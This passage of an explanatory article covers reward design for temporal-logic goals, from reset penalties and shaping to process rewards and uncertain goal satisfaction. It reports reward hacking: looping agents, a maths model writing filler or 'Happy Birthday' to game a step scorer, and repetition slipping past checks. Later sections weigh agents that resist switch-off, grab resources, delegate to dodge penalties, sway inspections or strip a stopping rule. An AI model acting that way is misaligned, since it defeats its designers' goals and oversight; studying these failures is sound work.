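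The automaton can cause problems even if the building doesn't. For the goal "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", once it starts checking one half, it can't switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its starting state while the robot stays where it is. Each reset carries a penalty, which must be large enough that no policy gains by resetting forever. If every policy that resets forever does so in at least 0.5 per cent of steps, a penalty above 200 makes the average reward of these policies negative, whereas a policy that stops resetting averages at least 0. The designer doesn't know this percentage in advance, so the penalty is another parameter that depends on the building.

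Even then, the guarantee covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current joint state. For FG a, consider an agent that sees a for one step and resets, sees it for two steps and resets, then three, and so on. The resets become so rare that the average reward is the same as if the agent had settled at a. But Kazemi and colleagues point out that this policy, which never stops changing, fails the goal.

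They compared their method with two older ones, Hahn and colleagues' random stop and Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues' two discount factors. For each method and task, they tried 200 combinations of settings, with 10 million training steps and no episode resets. On many tasks, no combination worked for either older method, while theirs had at least one that succeeded on every task. The results were closer when the older methods could use resets and all three were tuned by hand. On a small frozen lake, their method took 1 second, compared with 20 for the random stop and 10 for the two discount factors. On a grid with 1,296 states, it took 16 seconds, compared with about 3 for each of the others.

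Kazemi and colleagues also let the agent pursue a second reward among the policies that meet the goal, and their example shows how little GF g requires. The agent earns 1 for each step it stays in one state, but must keep visiting another, labelled a. If it stays for k steps between visits, its average reward per step is k/(k + 2), or 0.99 when k is 198. If it makes each stay longer than the last, its long-run average is exactly 1, and it still visits a infinitely often.

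In the same way, a courier that earns money from deliveries could delay each return to the depot longer than the last without ever violating GF depot. A designer who wants regular visits has to include a maximum interval in the goal, such as "never more than 100 steps between visits". The first gap of more than 100 steps settles that goal as false, so the designer can encode it with a one-off penalty, like the other goals that only a violation can settle.

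Kazemi and colleagues learn a fixed policy for both aims by using a machine that occasionally tests whether the agent can still meet the goal. At each step, a test begins with a small probability β, and the machine then lowers every reward until the agent takes an accepting transition. A smaller β leaves the agent more time to collect the second reward. On the two-state example, the trained policy met the goal with probability 1 and earned an average reward of 0.999.

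### Accepting the bias in practice

Researchers who train neural networks on temporal goals don't always use these repairs. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that faithful training needs a more sophisticated objective than discounted visits, and they cite the random stop, the two discount factors and eventual discounting as options. But they train their policy on the per-visit reward described earlier with a single ordinary discount factor.

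Discounting at every step helps the courier learn which way to go from any square, because at γ = 0.99 each wasted step on the way to the depot lowers the value of all later visits by 1 per cent. Under eventual discounting, a wasted step doesn't lower this value, so the learner has to find its way by trial and error among actions of equal value. However, discounting at every step may also teach the agent to prefer frequent visits to guaranteed ones.

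Their tests on endless tasks also favor more visits, because they report the average number of accepting visits instead of the probability of satisfying the goal. On simulated robot tasks that required patrolling a sequence of zones repeatedly, their method averaged 2.44 visits and DeepLTL, an earlier system, averaged 2.13. On tasks that required reaching a zone and staying there, where every further step counts as a visit, their method averaged 2,503 and DeepLTL averaged 914.

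A finite test can't confirm that visits will go on forever, so it has to use a substitute measure. But if that measure is the average number of visits per run, a policy that makes 50 visits in half of its test runs and none in the rest would score 25, while one that makes 10 visits in every run would score 10.

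## Extra rewards for progress

With a one-off reward, an agent can take a very long time to succeed for the first time. Suppose a courier succeeds only if all ten of its moves are correct, with four actions to choose from each time. Moving at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and all the others earn the same reward of 0. After a success, the learner still has to work out which moves mattered, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem.

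Planners have similar trouble. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, describe an assistive robot that earns a reward of 100 when a patient takes medication after eating lunch. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may never reach that reward in its search, so nothing in the search favors starting with lunch. Designers often respond with reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for progress. These extra rewards can change which policies are best, depending largely on whether they cancel out over a run.

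### Rewarding approach but not charging for retreat

Suppose the courier starts ten steps from the door and earns 0.1 for every step that brings it closer, plus 1 for the delivery. Walking straight there earns 2. A courier that steps forward and back forever earns 0.1 every two steps, so it reaches 2 after 40 steps and keeps earning without limit. Discounting with γ at 0.99 doesn't fix this, because the endless loop is still worth about 5.0 and the delivery about 1.9.

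*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in a loop. In 2016, OpenAI described a similar result in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and didn't finish the race.

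These two loops suggest different repairs. The bicycle needed a charge for riding away, while the boat needed targets that paid only once.

### Making the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to charge for retreat. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

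γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, so the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0, leaving −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of extra reward can change which policies are best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

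For the courier, let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the door. Without discounting, a step forward earns 0.1 and a step back loses 0.1. With γ at 0.99, the first step forward earns 0.109 and the step back loses 0.09, so each loop still gains a little. Delivering is still better than looping forever, because the discounted extra rewards add up to exactly 1 in both an endless loop and an endless run that includes a delivery, and the run with the delivery also earns the delivery reward.

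The same argument applies from any point in a run. On endless discounted runs, the extra rewards still to come from state s are worth −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so they give it no new reason to act after its goal is settled. They also don't fix flaws in the original reward. With a discounted one-off bonus, the courier still prefers the chute that destroys one parcel in ten to the slow lift that always delivers, because the extra rewards add the same constant to the value of both options.

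### A reward for breaking the rules

Camacho and colleagues derive potentials automatically from a reward machine. They treat the machine as a small environment in which the agent can choose any transition, calculate the best discounted return from each machine state, and use the negative of that return as the potential.

The earlier coffee task illustrates this. With γ = 0.9, the best return is 1 from the state "has coffee" and 0.9 from the start. The potentials are therefore −0.9 at the start, −1 with coffee, and 0 in the two sinks, "finished" and "failed".

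| Move | Task reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| wait at the start | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| pick up the coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| step on a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| carry the coffee around | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| step on a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| reach the office with coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Step by step, this looks perverse. The robot earns 0.09 for doing nothing, 0 for picking up the coffee and 0.9 for stepping on a decoration. But the extra rewards of every endless run have a discounted total of 0.9:

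- Waiting forever earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9.
- Stepping on a decoration at once earns 0.9, then nothing.
- Waiting for five steps and then stepping on a decoration earns about 0.37 + 0.53 = 0.9.
- Picking up the coffee on the first step and reaching the office on the second earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The delivery also earns a discounted task reward of 0.9, for a total of 1.8, so the best policy still delivers as fast as possible.

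Camacho and colleagues chose the negative sign to encourage the robot to complete the task. The opposite sign looks more sensible, since waiting would give a reward of −0.09 and stepping on a decoration would give −0.9. Every endless run would then get −0.9 instead of 0.9. Both versions have the same best policies, but an agent can learn faster with one than the other because it reacts to individual rewards long before its estimates reflect whole runs.

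The cancellation requires the same γ in the extra reward and in the return. If a designer kept the numbers in the table but scored runs by their undiscounted total, 23 steps of waiting would earn 2.07, more than the 2 for an immediate delivery. The robot could always earn more by delaying the delivery further.

### What remains when the run is cut off

If a run stops after n steps and the learner treats this as a true ending, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't disappear. After ten steps of the coffee task, the extra rewards add up to:

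- 0.59 if the robot is still waiting at the start
- 0.55 if it is carrying the coffee
- 0.90 if it has stepped on a decoration

None of these runs meets the goal, yet the one that breaks the rule earns the most. This can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot with coffee has one step left and could reach the office on that step with probability p. If it tries, it earns 2 on success and 0.1 on failure, or 2p + 0.1(1 − p) on average. If it steps on a decoration instead, it earns 1 for certain. If p is below about 0.47, stepping on the decoration earns more on average, even though trying for the office is the only way to meet the goal.

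Setting the last state's potential to 0, wherever the run stops, removes the leftover. The failed attempt then earns 1 instead of 0.1, so trying is worth 1 + p and is always at least as good as the decoration. If the cutoff exists only for training, the learner can instead bootstrap at the cutoff, as with other time limits. Camacho, Chen and colleagues require the agent to take a special action at the end of the planning horizon, which would be a natural place to cancel the leftover.

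### Effects on learning

Camacho and colleagues tested their automatic shaping on four tasks in the office grid, ten building tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, and ten tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls, sometimes in a set order. They compared ordinary Q-learning, QRM, and QRM with shaping. QRM uses each experience to update the estimates for every state of the reward machine at once. They ran each method 30 times per environment.

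Shaping made QRM learn significantly faster in the two grids but didn't help in WaterWorld, the only environment where the agents used neural networks. Camacho and colleagues do not establish why. Shaping is also limited because the potential depends only on the machine's state. Until the robot picks up the coffee, every safe move earns the same 0.09, whether it leads towards the coffee or away from it.

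For tasks that recur forever, Shah and colleagues' method, CyclER, rewards each part of the task only once per round, which is also the fix the boat race needed. If the agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow zone, each zone is worth one third, and the agent can't earn the same third again until it completes the round. Circling between red and green therefore earns at most two thirds. CyclER considers all the direct paths through the automaton and, after the fact, rewards the agent for the one along which it got furthest.

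A finer version measures how close the agent is to the next zone and rewards the change in that measure, so the agent loses the reward it gained for moving closer if it moves away again. In three simulated environments, the best CyclER policies completed 1.8 to 2.6 rounds per test run on average. Policies trained with an unshaped reward for complete rounds, alongside a second reward unrelated to the goal, completed none and mostly pursued the second reward. Agents trained with two older graded rewards, tested in two of the environments, learned to increase those rewards without completing a round.

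### Monitors that give partial credit

A graded monitor replaces true and false with a number between 0 and 1. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a logic in which each label has a degree. A courier halfway to the door might satisfy "door" to degree 0.5. "Not" and "and" work as in discounted LTL. The degree of F g is the highest that g has reached so far in the run, and the degree of G s is the lowest that s has reached so far.

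Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor calculates the formula's current degree at every step and gives that number, times a fixed weight, as the reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes rewards that return the current value of Φ from rewards that return its improvement. The monitor returns the current value, so its rewards accumulate.

Suppose every run lasts 100 steps. At step 10, the courier can reach a locked side window where "door" has degree 0.9. From then on, F door has degree 0.9, so the courier collects 0.9 × 90 = 81 without delivering anything. A detour through parts of the building where "door" has degree 0 always reaches the door at step 40 and collects 60. The graded monitor therefore gives more reward for the window than for the detour. The ordinary true-or-false monitor gives 0 for the window and 60 for the detour, so the partial credit causes the error here.

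If the monitor rewarded only increases in the degree, the window would earn 0.9 in total and the detour would earn 1. The total would no longer grow with time, but a near miss would still earn almost as much as a delivery, so a courier would choose the window over a route that delivers with probability 0.85. To fix this, the designer has to take back the partial credit when the run ends.

For G s, one lapse lowers every later reward. In Adalat and Belardinelli's Cart-Pole task, "balanced" falls from 1 to 0 as the pole tilts from upright to 0.209 radians, and "always balanced" has a weight of 4. A single tilt to half the limit caps this reward at 2 per step for the rest of the run, and later tilts no larger than that don't lower it further. If the agent violates a safety formula outright, the monitor gives a fixed reward of 0 or less at every later step and blocks the rewards for all other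 formulas. The agent keeps the rewards it earned before the violation.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and each environment's usual hand-written reward in 12 environments. They measured "task completion", a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode that the agent never saw, and averaged it over training. Four of the environments show the range of results:

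| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Pendulum | 74% | 45% | 72% |
| Taxi | 71% | 47% | 53% |
| Frozen Lake | 59% | 62% | 59% |

The large gains in Acrobot and Pendulum show how much an agent can learn from partial credit. But at least for Cart-Pole, task completion is measured on a scale, as the average of how close the cart is to its target and how upright the pole is. A policy that always stops just short of the goal would score well on such a measure, so the completion percentages aren't probabilities of satisfying the goal.

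### Adding up a language model's steps

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics problems. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution, gives more frequent feedback. But if the reward is the sum of these scores, the language model can increase it by writing more high-scoring steps.

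Suppose a solution has steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, for a sum of 1.9. Adding three harmless remarks that score 0.9 each raises the sum to 4.6 without correcting the mistake, but the lowest score stays at −0.5. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore train on the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get 0. In practice, they give low scores much more weight than high ones and sum the weighted scores as usual, so the rest of the training code stays the same.

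They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a process reward model they had trained on human judgements of individual steps. When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed at training step 25. The language model had learned to write introductory thinking steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it risked mistakes. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30. Checking the final answers of a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

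With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached an average of 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent that Cheng and colleagues got by rewarding only correct answers. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent as many steps. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3 per cent.

At step 270, however, the model trained on the minimum alone also began to score well without solving anything, by writing replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether more will follow. The reported 49.3 per cent comes from the best saved version of the model and doesn't reflect this decline.

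The failure makes sense if we read the minimum as a temporal goal. It scores something like "every step is sound", an always-goal that a reply with no reasoning trivially meets, whereas the designer wanted "eventually a correct answer". The minimum stops the model from getting more reward by adding steps, but only the answer checks reward it for finishing the problem.

Answer checks can also pass bad responses. In a run on another model, with process rewards doubled, some long and highly repetitive responses passed the check. Training collapsed within five updates after they first appeared. Giving responses a reward of 0 when a test flagged them as repetitive didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the test missed.

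### Learning what success looks like

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, derive step rewards from the agent's own record instead of from human judgements. They compare how often each state and action occurred at step h of successful runs, w⁺, and of failed runs, w⁻. The reward is

outcome reward + λ × log(w⁺/w⁻),

where λ is a weight and the logarithm can't go above β or below −β. Moves that are more common in successes earn a bonus, and moves that are more common in failures cost something.

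These extra rewards don't cancel. They can add up to λβH over a run of H steps, so their total is limited only because H is fixed. Tsao and colleagues nevertheless prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the outcome reward, for any record of past runs and any positive λ and β. The proof relies on determinism because it means that if an action has led to success once, success is still possible after taking it again.

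That reasoning fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a chute delivers with probability 0.3 and a corridor with probability 0.9, but the courier has tried each only once, and the chute worked while the corridor failed. If λβ is 0.5, the chute scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the corridor 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. More data can correct this ranking if the courier keeps trying both.

Counting separately for each step number also helps prevent loops, because returning to a good square later earns nothing extra unless successful runs were also there at that step. In the experiments, though, Tsao and colleagues trained a single discriminator for all steps, which weakens this protection somewhat.

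The experiments covered robots, and Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, robots trained with the method consistently reached success rates above 80 per cent and learned faster than with the outcome reward alone. With π₀, a large pretrained robot model, the method needed about half as many steps to reach 90 per cent. A real robot arm passed 80 per cent on three tasks, but with only the outcome reward it had failed to improve on two of them. These results suggest the method tolerates some randomness in practice, which the proof doesn't cover.

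### Paying for progress, and the cost of discounting it

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to carry out tasks across several applications. Each task has automatic checks of the final result. For example, a request to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others has three checks, one for each alarm. ProCredit runs the checks after every turn and defines Φ as the fraction passed. The reward for a turn is half the change in Φ, so undoing a correct change subtracts exactly the reward that making it added, and looking something up adds nothing.

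Φ starts at 0, so an attempt's total is half its final Φ, plus 1 if it succeeds. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that gets two alarms right scores 0.33, and a complete success scores 1.5.

Ma and colleagues deliberately keep the leftover potential at the end as partial credit. Their training method compares a group of attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail and score 0, the model learns nothing from that task. Partial credit distinguished between failed attempts in 55 per cent of these all-failed groups for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 39 per cent for one with 9 billion.

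They prove that this credit leaves the best policies unchanged if some policy always completes the task. If none does, the credit can favour partial completion over success. Suppose success earns 1 and the credit adds half the fraction of checks passed. One policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time and passes no checks when it fails, so it averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another succeeds only 40 per cent of the time but passes nine checks in ten when it fails, so it averages more, at 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.87.

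The timing of the credit mattered more than the amount. With only the outcome reward, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 66.3 per cent of the standard test tasks. When Ma and colleagues added final progress to each attempt's score without crediting individual turns, it completed about the same share, 65.4 per cent. When they credited individual turns, it completed 71.5 per cent.

Discounting that credit undid much of the benefit, and more than all of it for the larger models:

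| Model size (parameters) | Outcome reward only | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3% | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 72.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% |

Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, an extra turn that changes nothing reduces the value, at earlier turns, of all later rewards by 5 per cent. Success after 31 turns has a value of 0.21 at the first turn, compared with 0.31 for success after 24 turns. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of cases.

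Writing the progress reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would make it cancel again under discounting, but the outcome reward would still shrink with every turn.

With discounting, the models took fewer turns and skipped some that they needed. On easy tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's average fell from 16.4 turns to 14.0, and its success rate fell from 95 to 89 per cent. On hard tasks, its average fell from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and its success rate roughly halved, from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent.

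## When the agent cannot be sure the goal is settled

In the examples so far, the courier has always known whether it has delivered the parcel. Suppose it now pushes the parcel through a hatch, where the parcel can get stuck, and has only a sensor to judge by. The goal "eventually delivered" may then be settled as true while the courier is still unsure.

Under a one-off bonus for true delivery, those doubts give the courier a reason to keep acting, because if the parcel hasn't arrived, another attempt raises the satisfaction probability. This reason comes from the goal itself. The bonus still passes all three checks, because once the parcel has arrived, nothing the courier does changes its return.

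If the courier knew for certain that the parcel had arrived, the one-off bonus would give it no reason to keep acting. A recurring bonus would still give it a reason to resist being switched off, and that reason comes from the translation of the goal into rewards rather than from uncertainty.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose the probability that the parcel has arrived is 0.5 before the courier looks at the sensor. The sensor reads "delivered" with probability 0.9 if the parcel has arrived and 0.1 if it hasn't, and its errors are independent. Each positive reading then multiplies the odds that the parcel has arrived by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so after n positive readings in a row, the probability that it hasn't arrived is 1/(9ⁿ + 1).

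Suppose also that a successful delivery is worth 1 and that a retry always fixes a failed delivery. If retrying carries no penalty, the expected gain from a retry equals the probability the agent still assigns to the delivery having failed.

| Positive readings in a row | Remaining doubt | Net gain from a retry that costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
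| 3 | 0.0014 | −0.009 |

If a retry carries no penalty, it is worth making after any number of readings. One retry would be enough if retries always worked, but if each fails one time in ten, n retries multiply the courier's doubt by 0.1ⁿ. That factor is never 0, so the courier never has a reason to stop.

With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a retry is worth making after two readings but not after three. A small penalty per step can push an agent towards risky shortcuts elsewhere, but here it gives the agent a reason to stop. It also leaves a 0.0014 chance that the parcel stays in the hatch. The penalty fails the third check, because the courier's return after a delivery depends on whether it keeps acting, but this only encourages it to stop.

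The usual step penalty for F g lasts until g truly holds, so the courier would keep losing reward while a parcel is stuck, which makes a retry more attractive. A penalty gives the courier a reason to stop only if it applies whether or not the parcel has arrived. It should also start only after the first attempt, because otherwise it can favor a less reliable route. With a penalty of 0.01 for every step of the journey, the earlier fast route, which loses one parcel in five, would earn 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while the slow, certain route would earn 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

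Looking again also has value, but only if the result could change what the courier does. Suppose each retry reduces the reward by 0.01 and the courier has three positive readings. A fourth reading has a 10 per cent chance of being negative, in which case a retry would be worth a net 0.002. The reading is therefore worth about 0.0002, and if taking it reduces the reward by more than that, the courier should stop looking.

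These numbers depend on the sensor's errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the sensor is stuck on "delivered". Three positive readings then leave a doubt of 0.015, and further positive readings increase it, because a long run without errors suggests that the sensor is stuck. The doubt never falls below 0.015 during an unbroken run of positive readings, so a retry with a penalty of 0.01 is always worth making.

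### Paying for the reading

A designer often can't observe the true outcome either, and may instead give a reward of 1 the first time the sensor reads "delivered". The courier knows for certain when the sensor has given that reading, so it has no reason to check further, even though there is still a 0.1 probability that the delivery failed.

But the goal is now "eventually a reading of 'delivered'", which the courier can meet without delivering anything. If it stands in the corridor with the parcel and takes 22 readings, at least one is positive with probability 1 − 0.9²² = 0.90. It would earn the same by delivering the parcel and taking one reading.

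Giving the courier exactly one reading removes the problem. A policy that delivers with probability p earns 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p on average, so a policy more likely to deliver earns more. This works only if the courier can't affect the sensor in any other way, for instance by covering it.

Another option is to reward changes in belief. A courier whose belief in delivery rises from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4, and it loses reward if the belief falls. After one positive reading, a second has a 0.82 chance of being positive, which would raise the belief to 0.988. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5. The average is still 0.9, so the courier gains nothing on average by looking again. A retry that always works raises the belief to 1 and earns 0.1, the same as under the bonus for true delivery. So the two rewards give the same incentives, as long as the belief is correct.

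### Reward machines with unreliable labels

Reward machines normally take labels such as "door" and "wet" as given. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that can only estimate them. The agents received the true reward during training, but they had to act without knowing the machine's true state. Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating it:

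- Naive tracking treats the most likely labels as correct.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every estimate as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the machine's state from the whole history, so it can take into account that repeated estimates share the same error.

In one task, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it digs in a square that it thinks has a 0.3 chance of containing gold. If it updates its belief as though each dig were independent, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.51 after a second dig in the same square, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The true chance stays at 0.3, because either every dig there yields gold or none does.

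In training, the robot with independent updating dug repeatedly in the same squares before going to the depot. The extra digs earned no reward, but they raised its belief that it had gold, which its estimates of future reward depended on. The naive robot dug up pyrite at a square it thought had a 0.6 chance of gold, then went straight to the depot. The robot with temporal dependency modelling dug in several different squares, which did raise its chance of having gold.

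Independent updating caused a worse failure in a cleaning task. Each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent couldn't see which were done until it entered the kitchen. As it waited outside, it became almost certain that all three were done, so it never went in. Across all four environments, an agent using temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as one given the true labels, but the method needs training data that includes the machine's true states, and a separate model for each task.

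More recent methods also base the reward on the agent's belief. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. At each step, the reward is the increase in the agent's belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed for good. Without discounting, the total reward can't exceed 1, however long the run lasts.

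The belief can still be wrong. In one example, a coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, but only two squares in 108 have coffee, so a detection justifies a belief of only 0.65. Each step the robot stays on that square, the method counts the same detection again, and the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. If the goal were "eventually coffee", the robot could earn another 0.31 in reward by standing still.

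In practice, Parac and colleagues end a run once the agent's belief that it has succeeded or failed reaches 0.5. For "eventually coffee", the run would end at the first detection, before the robot could earn any more reward but while its doubt was still 0.35. They also assume that the environment signals with certainty when a run has truly succeeded or failed, for example through a human supervisor. This removes much of the uncertainty during training about whether the goal is settled.

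The method was tested on six tasks, with one or two unreliable sensors in each. It mostly performed about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine, although its results on the hardest grid task got worse at the highest noise level. An older method that treated every label as correct did much worse with noise. When all three relevant sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small chances of a false success added up over a run and could end it too early.

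*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to label camera images and rewards the agent for changes in the expected total reward so far. Its belief update uses known facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't be open. On a simulated task of opening a drawer and a window, agents succeeded 98 per cent of the time with this update, 59 per cent when they treated the labels as correct, and 49 per cent with independent updating. On a task that required closing and locking both, agents with the belief update succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent with true labels. The vision-language model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer and window, and the belief update couldn't make up for that.

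### Counting paperclips and filling a cauldron

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent with a limited goal could keep working on it forever. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, and it has counted a million. It may have miscounted, or its memories may be false, so its confidence that it has succeeded is never exactly 1. Another count could reveal a mistake that it could then correct. If the agent has no other use for its time and resources, counting again has a higher expected value than stopping, and so does acquiring more resources to count with.

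The size of the target doesn't matter. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum discussion of the argument, starts from Bostrom's version with 32 paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, uses ten. But requiring an exact number changes what the agent does. An agent that needs at least 32 paperclips can make spare ones, as one participant in the discussion suggests. If it needs exactly 32, a spare could ruin a correct result, so it has to count them.

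The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar point with the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The broom's only aim is to maximize the probability that a cauldron is full. Even at 99.9 per cent, it would use any spare resources to raise the probability further, for example by adding more water.

Whether the broom has a reason to continue after filling the cauldron depends on when the cauldron has to be full. If being full once is enough, filling it settles the goal, and the broom has a reason to continue only if it doubts that it has succeeded. If the cauldron has to be full at the end of the run, the goal isn't settled until then, because the cauldron could leak or someone could empty it. Guarding it is then part of the goal, even for a broom that can see it is full.

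These arguments describe an ideal agent that maximises expected value, not how any trained system behaves. They do hold for the courier, which always gains by retrying without penalty. The gold-mining robot behaved similarly on a small scale. It couldn't be sure it had gold, so it dug in several squares to improve its chances. Each move there carried a penalty of 0.02, which gave it a reason to stop eventually.

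### Costs, deadlines and confidence thresholds

The simplest reply is to penalize effort, which answers the argument as stated. No action can gain more than the remaining doubt, so if the doubt keeps falling, any fixed penalty per action eventually outweighs the gain. In the courier's original example, even a penalty of one in a million stops the retries after seven positive readings in a row. Another suggestion in the forum discussion, telling the machine to make its paperclips and halt as quickly as possible, works the same way because it penalizes delay.

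The penalty has to cover everything the agent might use, though. One participant notes that it should also apply to any other agents acting on its behalf, since otherwise the agent could delegate the checking without penalty. If the courier is penalized only for its own steps, taking over every camera in the building in a single step incurs no more penalty than glancing at the hatch.

If the goal is "delivered within 100 steps", however, a retry after step 100 can't change whether the courier met it. A courier with a reliable clock knows then that the goal is settled, so it has no reason to retry even if it is unsure whether it succeeded. The reward must depend on whether the parcel had actually arrived by step 100. If it depends on a later inspection, the courier has a reason to influence that inspection.

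The deadline doesn't limit effort before step 100. A courier that finishes at step 40 and can retry without penalty will use the remaining 60 steps, and a more capable agent could do a lot in that time. A courier that doubts its clock also has a reason to continue after step 100, in case time remains.

The forum discussion is mainly about a third reply, which is to require the machine only to be sure enough, say 99 per cent. One objection is that the machine could never be certain it had reached 99 per cent, so it would start checking its own confidence. The answer in the original post is that the machine only has to be 99 per cent sure, and doesn't have to know that it is. A program can compare its stored confidence with 0.99 and halt.

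This answers the objection, but the threshold can still cause problems, depending on where the designer puts it. A stopping rule added to an agent that still maximises its chance of success works against the agent's aim. Participants point out that an agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove the rule. Even without rewriting itself, a courier just below the threshold could choose the most extreme action available, such as sending a hundred couriers with replacement parcels, because the rule applies only after the action.

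One participant proposes that the agent choose at random among all actions that would reach the threshold, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. This removes the reason to choose the most extreme action. But the agent still maximises whenever no action reaches the threshold, which gives it a reason to turn itself into an agent that always maximises.

If the threshold is part of the reward instead, the agent earns 1 for reaching a belief of 0.99. With a correct belief and independent errors, this is much harder to exploit than a reward for the first positive reading. A courier that hasn't delivered needs three more positive readings than negative ones, and the chance of ever getting that far ahead is (0.1/0.9)³, or 1 in 729. But because the agent is now rewarded for confidence, it might change how it forms beliefs, for example by ignoring negative readings.

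A threshold can also be out of reach. If the courier's sensor is stuck on "delivered", readings alone never raise the courier's belief above 0.985, half a percentage point short of the threshold, so a courier that can't retry would keep looking forever. Parac, Nodari and colleagues found a similar problem when they treated an event as real only if its estimated probability was above a fixed threshold. The agent learned the coffee task with a threshold of 0.7 but learned nothing with 0.9, because none of the sensors could justify that much confidence and the method rejected every detection.
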